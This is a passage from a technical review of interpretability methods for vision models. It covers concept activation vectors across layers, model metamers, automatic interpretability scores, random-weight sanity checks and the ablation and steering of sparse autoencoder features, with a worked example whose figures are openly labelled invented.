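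The scores vary much less across layers than before, but the training penalises their variance. A second penalty, with a third of the weight, keeps the new directions close to the old ones. Low variance after such training shows that the optimisation worked, but it can't show that the model represents the concept in the same way at every layer. If the layers do differ, the method hides differences that a researcher would want to know about.

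Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs with the same label represent different components of a concept at different layers. They generated images that strongly activate the "car" CAV at successive layers of the ResNet50. The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. Synthetic images are weak evidence, as the layer-by-layer check of feature visualizations showed, but the idea fits what researchers know about early and late units. It would also explain why the consistency error is lower than for random directions but not close to the minimum.

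On this view, a disagreement between layers is information about the model. A box-like shape may count toward one class and a car door toward another. A researcher who labels both directions "car" then creates the contradiction by giving two things the same name. The "zebra" example might have a similar explanation if early layers represent "striped" and "zigzagged" partly through the same contrasts.

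Agreement between layers doesn't prove that the label is right, either. The entangled CAVs in the skin-cancer study also gave consistent scores across layers. If an unwanted concept appears alongside the labelled one in the training images, it can influence the CAVs at every layer in the same way.

### Metamers

CAVs follow one named concept at a time, whereas metamers test everything a layer keeps or discards, without anyone having to name a concept. The term comes from research on colour vision. People have three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds the same way to both. Similarly, two images are metamers for a layer if they produce the same activations there.

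The set of images that produce the same activations as a reference image can grow from one layer to the next but never shrink. Suppose a layer computes only the sum of two pixels. A reference image with values 3 and 1 gives 4, and so do images with values 2 and 2 or 0 and 4. All later layers then have the same activations for these three images, although earlier layers may have different activations for each.

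Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this to compare models with people. They start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ holds a layer's activations for a photograph and $A'$ holds those for the new image. Unlike most methods for feature visualization, this one includes no preference for natural-looking images, because the aim is to find out what the model accepts.

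After 24,000 steps the match is close but not exact, so the researchers set two conditions. The metamer's activations had to match the photograph's more closely, on three measures, than the activations of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. The model also had to assign the metamer to the same category as the photograph. If a metamer meets both conditions and people can't recognise it, the model ignores differences that matter to people.

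To test this, the researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bears, chairs and trucks. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time, and people recognise about 89% of ordinary photographs under these conditions. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original.

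The first ten models included older convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet50, and five trained on larger data sets. The result was the same for all ten:

| Layer used for the metamer | Appearance | Recognition by people | Recognition by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Close to the photograph | High | High |
| Middle | Increasingly distorted | Falling | High |
| Late | Mostly like noise | Near chance | High |

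For metamers from late layers, the researchers found no reliable pattern even in participants' mistakes. Four models trained without labels gave similar results, so category labels aren't the cause. Models that had learned to rely less on texture and more on shape did no better. Some of the tested models were among the best available at predicting responses in the brain's visual areas, so good predictions on ordinary images guarantee little about unusual ones.

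Feather and colleagues tested five vision models that had undergone adversarial training. At each step of this training, an algorithm finds a small change to the image that misleads the model, and the model then learns to classify the altered image correctly. People recognised these models' metamers significantly more often than those of standard models. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained models were still harder to recognise than photographs. The results also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because people chose among only 16 categories, and a vague outline can be enough to pick the right icon.

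A model's resistance to misleading changes can't stand in for the metamer test. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation between resistance and how recognisable the metamers were was 0.31, which wasn't significant. Penalising rough images when generating the metamers also made them easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did. However, such a penalty acts as a prior, which defeats the purpose of the test.

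Other models usually fail to recognise the metamers too. In tests by Feather and colleagues, other networks generally misclassified late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 combinations of model and layer, the metamers that other models recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a model ignores is therefore peculiar to that model, rather than something every system must ignore to recognise objects. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, because other networks recognise metamers from adversarially trained models more often.

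### Metamers for several models, and metamers that people help to shape

If the peculiarities differ from model to model, an image optimised for several models should contain fewer of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by taking a few optimisation steps on one model, then a few on the next, in rotation. They matched activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each model's depth and had about 25 other models classify the resulting images. Average accuracy was 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late ones. In most of their previous experiments, accuracy on late-layer metamers had stayed below 20%.

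Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even from late layers, but groups of ordinary transformers didn't. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other models often misclassified. People might well have recognised those images, but the researchers ran no experiment with viewers, so this result is a reason for caution about using models as judges.

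An ensemble metamer also doesn't improve any of the models in the group. It belongs to the overlap between all their sets of metamers. If the images in that overlap are recognisable, the models have something sensible in common, but each one still has noise-like metamers of its own.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual procedure by starting with a photograph and gradually changing it in a direction the model provides. In each trial, a participant sees the original and the altered image in random order, then sees one of them again and reports which one it was. Two correct answers in a row make the next change smaller, and a mistake makes it larger. The size of the change settles near the point where the participant is right about 71% of the time, which the researchers treat as the boundary of what looks the same.

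Kamao and colleagues showed eight people images in their peripheral vision. The images were changed along directions taken from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50. These directions described texture, meaning which units tend to be active together regardless of where in the image. Participants were much less sensitive to changes along directions from the earliest of the three layers than from the two later ones. The units of measurement aren't easily comparable between layers, but four separate measures of how much the images had changed showed the same trend. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layer agrees less well with human vision than the later ones.

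This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues, who found that metamers from early layers were easier to recognise than those from late layers. Both results can be true because the tests detect different failures. An early layer discards very little, so an image that matches its activations has to look like the photograph. But the layer also registers fine differences that people don't notice, and the newer method detects these. A late layer has the opposite problem of discarding differences that are obvious to people. The newer study was small and covered only texture in one network, so it's unclear how general its result is.

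### What an unrecognisable metamer means for a single feature

All the features a researcher can read from a layer, such as units, SAE features and positions along a CAV, are computed from that layer's activations. If a noise-like metamer exactly reproduces a photograph's activations, it also reproduces all of these features. A feature that reliably responds to dog faces in photographs will then be just as active on an image in which nobody can see a dog. A description that holds for photographs can therefore fail completely on other images, and further study of the same layer's activations could not reveal the difference.

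The description may still be correct for ordinary images, which almost all the viewer tests and label comparisons use. We also can't tell from the metamer which feature is responsible, because the optimisation matches thousands of activations at once. An earlier unit may respond to a pattern of pixels that never occurs in photographs, which would affect every feature that depends on it.

Recognisable metamers prove even less about features. Feather and colleagues note that a layer that copied its input would have perfect metamers. Such a layer would contain no feature more complex than a pixel. A person may also recognise a bird in a metamer by its outline when the feature being tested is supposed to represent its stripes.

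### Which layers to test, and what to do when they disagree

The researcher should choose the layers before computing any scores, so that the results can't influence the choice. A reasonable selection includes the layer of interest, its neighbours, and a few others spread over the model's depth. TCAV isn't informative in layers where the CAV performs poorly (Nicolson and colleagues require at least 90% accuracy) or where no nonlinear step follows. For each remaining layer, including those with no significant effect, the report should give the CAV accuracy, the average TCAV score and its spread over repeated runs, and the null. It should give the CAV's consistency error alongside those of an optimised direction and a random one, because raw errors from different layers aren't comparable.

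Suppose feature S belongs to layer 10 of a 12-layer transformer. The researcher trains "striped belly" CAVs at five layers, using images of plain birds in the same surroundings for contrast, and computes TCAV scores for the class "pine siskin". The results are invented.

| Layer | CAV accuracy | TCAV score | Null | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| 6 | 92% | 0.36 | 0.49 | Yes |
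| 8 | 94% | 0.53 | 0.50 | No |
| 10 | 96% | 0.78 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 11 | 96% | 0.82 | 0.50 | Yes |

Layer 4 is excluded because its CAV is too inaccurate. Testing only layer 6 would suggest that striped bellies count against a siskin, while testing only layer 10 would suggest the opposite. The four remaining scores average 0.62, a mild positive influence that describes none of the layers well.

The difference between the scores in layers 6 and 10 is large and statistically significant, so the researcher checks whether the concept's meaning also differs. She tests both CAVs on new photographs of barred wings, reeds and fences, none of which shows a striped belly. The layer 6 CAV classifies 74% of them as "striped belly", compared with 28% for the layer 10 CAV. The layer 6 direction therefore mostly represents stripes of any kind and needs a different name. Its negative score no longer contradicts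 the layer 10 score, because many birds in the collection are more boldly striped than a siskin. The researcher now limits the claim about striped bellies to layers 10 and 11. If the test had found no such difference, she would have had to report the conflict as unexplained.

To follow S itself, the researcher can take a small step along its decoder column in layer 10 and look for the best matching direction in layer 11. In this invented example, the "striped belly" CAV in layer 11 has a consistency error of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for an optimised direction and 1.0 for a random one. Its error is a third of the way from the optimised direction's to the random one's, so the CAV captures much, but not all, of what S passes on to layer 11.

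The metamers have to match layer 10 or an earlier layer, because matching only layer 11 would let S change. The researcher makes metamers of 40 photographs of birds with striped bellies and asks viewers whether each shows a striped bird, a plain bird, reeds or a fence. Viewers are right 88% of the time for layer 4 and 27% for layer 10, where guessing would give 25%. Yet S's average activation is 7.5 on the layer 10 metamers and 7.6 on the photographs. The description "stripes, most strongly on bellies" therefore needs the words "in photographs". If a second bird model also fails to recognise these metamers, quirks of the first model probably explain the viewers' errors, and the researcher could repeat the test on an adversarially trained version of it.

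## Using automatic scores and comparing them with untrained controls

Most of the tests so far are expensive because they need viewers. The 2023 comparison of nine models cost about $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2024 that testing every unit of 835 models in the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. Label matching needs no viewers, but it only covers attributes that somebody has labelled. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that a program can compute for any feature. They also want scores that are fast enough to compute millions of times, because these can serve as training goals, so that networks learn more understandable units.

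Automatic scores replace the human viewer with an image similarity measure or a language model. So a researcher has to check how well the replacement matches human judgment and whether an untrained feature would score just as high.

### A program that takes the viewers' test

Zimmermann and colleagues kept the choice between two images and gave the viewer's job to DreamSim, a model of image similarity tuned to people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Each trial has a set of strongly activating references $E^+$, a set of weakly activating references $E^-$, and two test images, $q^+$ (strong) and $q^-$ (weak). If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between an image and the images in a set, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

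$$p = \sigma\Big(c\,\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, and $c$ sets how quickly $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

In a made-up trial, $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. The term in square brackets is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, and with $c = 6$ the probability is 0.92.

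The score agrees well with viewers' accuracy. Across the nine models in the 2023 study, the average scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98. For single units, the correlation was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the highest possible correlation was 0.82, because human results based on 30 answers per unit are quite noisy. They fitted only one number, $c$, using just 5% of those units.

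They then used the score to predict results that nobody had collected yet. In both Inception-V1 and ResNet50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people take the test. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is unusually good evidence for an automatic score because the prediction was made before the test.

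It is evidence that the score predicts how people do on this particular test, though, and people can pass part of the test by ruling out the wrong answer. The formula contains the same shortcut. Rearranged, the square bracket is

$$[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\,] + [\,s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\,]$$

The left part measures which test image resembles the strong references more, and the right part measures which one resembles the weak references more. In the invented trial they contribute 0.25 and 0.15. If the strong references had nothing in common, the left part would be about 0, and the right part alone would still give a probability of 0.71. Comparing the score with viewers' answers can't reveal this problem, because the viewers saw the same weak references. Dropping the right part would remove the shortcut, but the new score would need to be compared with people's answers separately.

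Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to measure more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception-V1 scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5, whereas there was no relation among the nine models in the 2023 study. Some models had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, which accounted for much of the difference between models. In an initial exploratory test on SAEs, the team found no systematic difference between SAE features and the original layer.

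They also followed one ResNet50 through 100 passes over its training images. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, training a network to maximise this score may favour simple features such as colours.

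### Similarity among the top images

A simpler kind of score measures only how much the images that activate a feature look alike. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, a forerunner of the 2024 work, averages the similarity between the five images that activate a feature most. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in an older network such as AlexNet.

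The researchers checked LPIPS against people by applying it to the same test the viewers took, using units of a ResNet50. It predicted viewers' choices moderately well for the two earlier stages of the network, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but did worse for later stages. This is probably because LPIPS responds to colours and textures, and two photographs of dogs can have very different textures. The researchers therefore limited most of their analysis to an early stage, where the directions they found by clustering activations scored higher than single neurons.

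The score also ignores everything below the top five images, so feature S would do very well on it.

The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced for SAEs, uses every image in a collection. Chiaburu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{l \neq i} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$ according to a separate image model. A pair of images counts fully only if both activate the feature strongly.

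In this form the score has a serious flaw, because it divides by the number of all pairs, including pairs on which the feature is inactive. Suppose S had an activation of 1 on its 620 photographs and 0 on the other 9,380, and suppose the 620 photographs were identical. S would be perfectly consistent but would score only 620 × 619 / (10,000 × 9,999), or 0.004. A feature with an activation of 1 on every photograph would be useless for telling them apart, yet it would score 0.5 if the average similarity in the collection were 0.5. Dividing by the total weight $\sum a_i a_l$ instead of $n(n-1)$ would raise S's score to 1 and leave the other feature's at 0.5. Anyone who reports this score should state the divisor.

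### A language model that names the feature

Bills and colleagues introduced the autointerpretability score in 2023 for research on language models. One language model writes a description of a feature based on examples that activate it. Then the same model, or another, uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new examples. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

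For illustration, take four patches with true activations of 0, 2, 8 and 10 and predictions of 1, 1, 7 and 9. The true values have a mean of 5 and lie −5, −3, 3 and 5 away from it. The predictions have a mean of 4.5 and lie −3.5, −3.5, 2.5 and 4.5 away from it. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives 58. The squared differences add up to 68 for the true values and 51 for the predictions, so

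$$r = \frac{58}{\sqrt{68 \times 51}} \approx 0.98$$

Halving all the predictions would leave $r$ unchanged. The score rewards getting the pattern right and ignores the overall level.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this to images in September 2026. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in every cell. For each SAE feature, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. One of Google's Gemma language models read the captions from five of these images, along with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and named what the active cells had in common. It then read the captions from the other five images and five random ones, 160 cells in all, and predicted the feature's activation in each cell.

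As a check, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their cells. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. It also depends on the language model used. For the same SAE, average scores ranged from 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.35 with a medium-sized one. A low score can therefore mean that the feature is obscure, that the caption left out what matters, or that the language model was too weak. The captions are a particular worry for S, since one such as "brown and white feathers" could describe a striped belly without mentioning the stripes.

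A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description either. In an example from Chiaburu and colleagues, the language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.76. But one of the cells it was given when writing the description showed blue sky and white clouds, and the feature's activation there was 6, the same as for a curled green leaf. The feature may respond to whatever is behind the bird. The background in bird photographs is often green, so "green vegetation" predicts well.

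The choice of test images makes the problem worse. S is active on 6.2% of photographs, so a random sample of five includes, on average, only 0.3 that activate it. The test therefore compares the top of the feature's range with photographs that mostly don't activate it. In an invented run for S, the description "striped belly" scores 0.79 on this test and "stripes" scores 0.76. When the test uses photographs from all four bands of activation, "striped belly" scores 0.41 and "stripes", the better description, scores 0.68.

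### How well the language model stands in for people

In the small survey about "branches" and "water", people predicted activations on 20 images, using a simpler scale from 0 to 2. Chiaburu and colleagues compared people's success on each image with the language model's. They left out the six images on which the feature was inactive, since a correlation is undefined when all the true values are equal. On the other 14, the correlation between people's success and the model's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

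That interval covers everything from a very weak relationship to a strong one. The design is a bigger limitation, because each of the 14 points is an image and the survey covered only two features. The result suggests that images on which people predict badly are also hard for the language model. Supporting a score for features would require evidence that the features on which the model does well are the ones people understand. Two features are too few to show this, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had human results for hundreds of units.

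The language model also scored higher than the participants on both features (0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), so its score may overstate how well a person could use the same description.

### Scores that disagree

Scores that measure the same property should rank SAEs in a similar order. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this with 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image models and three collections of photographs. The table shows their published results averaged by SAE type. The matching pursuit type picks its features one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

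| SAE type | Share of features active per patch | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Keeps the highest activations | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The ReLU type has the best monosemanticity score and matching pursuit the worst, but matching pursuit has the best autointerpretability score. Both scores are supposed to measure how understandable the features are, yet the published figures give a correlation of about −0.33 between them over all 27 combinations.

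All 27 SAEs reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation, so good reconstruction did not separate high scores from low ones. The sparser SAEs tended to contain at least one pair of nearly identical directions, although in theory a dictionary with few active features should have nearly perpendicular ones. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of those correlations had the expected sign. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable.

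I think the conclusion is right, but some of the disagreement has mundane causes. The monosemanticity scores in the table rank in the same order as the shares of active features, as the divisor $n(n-1)$ would produce. The divisor may also help explain why one image model's raw values scored higher than its SAE features on monosemanticity but lower on autointerpretability, since raw values are rarely zero. Two of the three SAE types were also hardly sparse. At 20% of 12,288 features, about 2,460 are active on every patch, compared with 38 in the dictionaries that Colin and colleagues showed to viewers.

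The two scores could also differ even if both worked perfectly, because the monosemanticity score compares whole images, while the autointerpretability score in this version works with small cells. For example, a feature for stripes is active on a siskin, a fence and a reed bed. These look very different as whole photographs, so the feature would get a low monosemanticity score, but a language model reading captions of the striped cells could still describe it easily.

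### Three kinds of random control

When scores disagree, one way to decide which to trust is to calculate each score on something that contains no learned features and see whether it drops. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trace this idea to a 2018 paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that matter for a model's output. If the map looks much the same after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, it can't be showing what the model learned, however sensible it looks.

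For features, researchers can randomise different parts of the pipeline:

| What is random | What it means if the score stays as high |
|---|---|
| The feature's activations | The score doesn't depend on the images |
| The SAE's weights, on a trained image model | Training the SAE didn't raise the score |
| The image model's weights, with an SAE trained on its activations | Training the image model didn't raise the score |

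Klotz and colleagues ran the first two controls on CLIP, using photographs of birds and of everyday scenes. They compared trained SAEs of all sizes and types with an SAE that still had its random starting weights, and with random activations.

| Score | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|
| Match with labelled attributes (F1) | Clear drop | Clear drop |
| Response to edited images (TAPAScore) | Near zero | Near zero |
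| Monosemanticity score | Little change | Little change |
| FMS, which predicts attributes from features | Little change for birds, drop for everyday scenes | Little change for birds, drop for everyday scenes |
| CKNNA, which checks whether similar images stay close together | Higher than for trained SAEs | Drop |

The increase in CKNNA makes sense because random weighted sums tend to preserve distances, so images with similar activations in CLIP also have similar values in an untrained SAE. Training an SAE to use only a few features at a time can disturb those distances. CKNNA measures how well the SAE preserves CLIP's similarities between images, which has little to do with whether people can understand a feature.

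Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged the monosemanticity score over a whole dictionary, although it was meant for single features. An average can hide a minority of very good features, so the score might still help to find individual features worth examining. But it doesn't support a claim that a dictionary as a whole is interpretable.

Even the scores that passed don't fall to zero for an untrained SAE. F1 stays above zero partly because the matching procedure picks the best feature for each attribute, and a larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match. Suppose 50 of 5,000 photographs have an attribute and each feature is active on 50 photographs chosen at random. A typical feature is active on none or one of the photographs with the attribute. The best of 128 such features will probably be active on three of them, for an F1 of 0.06, and the best of 7,680 on five,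 for an F1 of 0.10. Klotz and colleagues found that the F1 of untrained SAEs grew with dictionary size for both image models and both collections. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's F1 from the trained one's before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

### SAEs that are only partly random

An SAE with entirely random weights is easy to outperform. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used stronger controls, fixing some parts at random values and training the rest. The experiments mostly used Gemma-2-2B, a language model. One version froze the decoder. Another froze the encoder weights and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

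To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. A second language model used each description to guess which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the paper's summary figures, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. The gaps were also small on other common benchmarks, such as 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a labelled concept from a single feature. The researchers conclude that current benchmarks aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

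How surprising this is depends on how random the SAEs were. One of the high interpretability scores, 0.88, came from a soft-frozen SAE, whose encoder was trainable and whose directions could still change a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a layer with 2,304 values, almost any useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a random start, since two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine with a useful direction about 30 times higher than chance would typically give.

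The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for readability, because a description has to explain when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. Training made a clear difference here. Only about 30% of the features with frozen encoders scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. But 30% of a dictionary with 73,728 features is about 22,000, more than enough to fill a page with hand-picked examples.

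Korznikov and colleagues also studied images, comparing published SAEs for four layers of CLIP with copies given random weights. For rarely active features from both, they showed images at four levels of activation, from the highest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained and random features weren't always easy to tell apart. The comparison was informal, and the people making it knew which features were random. A better version would mix the sets of images, hide which SAE each came from, and have viewers rate them. This would take little work, and the result would be easier to interpret than most automatic scores.

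### Structure that survives random weights

Heap and colleagues randomised the model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. The interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for small models. The scores fell close to chance when the researchers instead gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, so that the input carried no consistent information.

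It is tempting to conclude that the scores are worthless, but there is a good reply, which Heap and colleagues discuss themselves. A random network isn't an empty one. It still receives real data, and it passes much of the structure in the data along. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few patterns, with directions in the columns of $D$ and strengths in $z$. A layer with random weights $W$ then computes

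$$W x = W(D z) = (W D)\, z$$

The random layer changes the directions but not the strengths $z$. If a patch contains only stripes, at strength 2, its activations after that layer lie along a single new direction, also at strength 2. An SAE could find that direction, and a viewer could correctly call it "stripes", even though the network had learned nothing.

The equation leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers. Heap and colleagues included these steps in simulations with a small random network, and found signs that such networks can also create the appearance of structure. Pure noise became easier to summarise with a few features after passing through the network, almost as easy as structured data. They don't settle which effect matters more in large models. The near-chance scores with random word codes suggest to me that noise alone doesn't produce features that a language model can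 describe.

The vision model that Zimmermann and colleagues followed through training, a ResNet50, also had a machine interpretability score above chance before training began. Its units depended strongly on colour. A unit with random weights can easily respond most to blue photographs, for example, and a viewer or a program can then predict that it will respond to a photograph of the sea.

So a high score for a random network doesn't refute the claim that people can understand a feature. It undermines a different claim, that the feature shows what the model learned. Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates the two better. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over different words,

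$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word $w$. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract things. In random models, features mostly stuck to one or a few words at every depth. An equivalent for images might measure how well average colour or fine contrast alone predicts a feature's activation.

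The difference between trained and random models also depends on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful features from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't a simple pattern in the input, so a random network can't just pass it along.

### Controls for feature S

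Stripes are a simple pattern, so a random network could plausibly pass them along, and S needs all three controls. In the collection of 5,000 photographs, 1,000 of them labelled "striped belly", S is active on 800 and has an F1 of 0.67. For the control with random activations, the researcher makes 7,680 lists of 800 photographs drawn at random. An average list contains 160 striped bellies. The best list should contain about 199, which gives an F1 of 2 × 199 / (800 + 1,000), or 0.22. For the other controls she uses an untrained SAE on the same layer, and an SAE trained on a copy of the bird model with random weights. In each case she takes the best feature for "striped belly". (Apart from the calculation for random activations, the results are invented.)

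| Control | Best F1 | Gain of S |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Untrained SAE, trained bird model | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Trained SAE, untrained bird model | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The untrained SAE does better than random activations because even a random direction in the trained bird model picks up some information about birds. S scores 0.37 higher than the untrained SAE's 0.30, but the untrained SAE is a weak baseline, since a feature active on every photograph would score 0.33. The researcher should also repeat the controls with several random starts, because a single untrained SAE could score unusually high or low by chance.

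The last row is the most demanding. An SAE can find a feature with an F1 of 0.41 in an untrained model, presumably because random weights preserve fine stripes. The relevant figure for the researcher's claim that S matches the label "striped belly" is still 0.67, but only the gain of 0.26 supports a claim that training taught the bird model to represent striped bellies. That gain may also include whatever else in the photographs goes along with the stripes.

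## From readable features to an understood model

The controls suggest that the bird model learned something about striped bellies during training, but a model can represent something without using it. We need three more checks before readable features support the claim that we understand the model. Changing a feature should change the output in the way its description predicts. The readable features should account for a known share of the representation. A second SAE should also find the same features, and if it doesn't, the claim about them has to be weaker.

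### Removing a feature or turning it up

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from a layer and lets the rest of the network run. Steering sets the feature to a chosen value, usually a high one. The obvious way to do either is to encode the activations $e$ with the SAE, change one entry of $z$, and pass the decoded result on. However, the reconstruction $\hat{e}$ is imperfect, so the output could change even if nobody had touched a feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back:

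$$e' = (e - \hat{e}) + \hat{e}' = e + (z_k' - z_k)\,d_k$$

Everything cancels except a step along the feature's own decoder column $d_k$. For ablation, $z_k'$ is 0.

They tried this on a CLIP-based bird classifier. One feature's top images showed blue feathers, and suppressing it on a photograph of a blue jay changed the answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" feature in a DINOv2-based model that labels every part of a scene. The model relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels hardly changed. These are good tests because we can use the feature's description to predict the new answer, not just that the answer will change. But the features were hand-picked, and there is no count of how often such predictions fail.

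Sharma (2026) did count, in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, and got a less encouraging result. The model sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight readable SAE features, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most. The table shows averages over the eight features. The score is the model's output for the correct family before it is converted to a probability.

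| Change | Drop in score | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same kind | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature from the whole image | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature from the whole image | 0.000 | 0% |

The features point to parts of the image that matter, but the model gives the same answers when the features are removed. The contrast is sharpest for a feature that mostly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring its region changed 54% of the answers, the most of any feature, while removing the feature lowered the score by 0.012, the least of any. Blurring removes all the evidence in a region, whichever features represent it, and Sharma concludes that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features. The random-feature control is weak because a random feature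 may well be inactive on the image, in which case removing it changes nothing. A feature with similar activation would be a fairer comparison.

### Steering thousands of features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set one feature at a time to a very high value on every patch. They then measured how CLIP's probabilities for a vocabulary of 5,000 words changed. Their score adds up the squared changes:

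$$S_f = \sum_w (\tilde{P}_w - P_w)^2$$

where $P_w$ and $\tilde{P}_w$ are the average probabilities of word $w$ before and after steering. If steering moves nearly all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, the score is about 0.1, which was their threshold for calling a feature steerable. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features passed (11%), and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word.

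The score measures how focused the effect is, not whether it fits the description. As Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would still pass. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, compare each feature's effect with its name. They used an automatic tool to name each of 65,536 CLIP features from the 1,197 Broden concepts, and measured readability by how well the name matched the feature. Then they turned up each feature on a blank white image, prompted a language model that receives its visual input from CLIP for a one-word description of the image, and compared that word with the name. The table divides the features at the average of each score.

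| | Steers well | Steers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Unclear | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Among the readable features, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the unclear ones, so readability is only a weak guide to whether a feature will steer the model as expected from its name. The test may understate how well some features steer, though. A feature that represents stripes might have little effect on a blank image, where there is nothing to put the stripes on.

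### When the description is at fault

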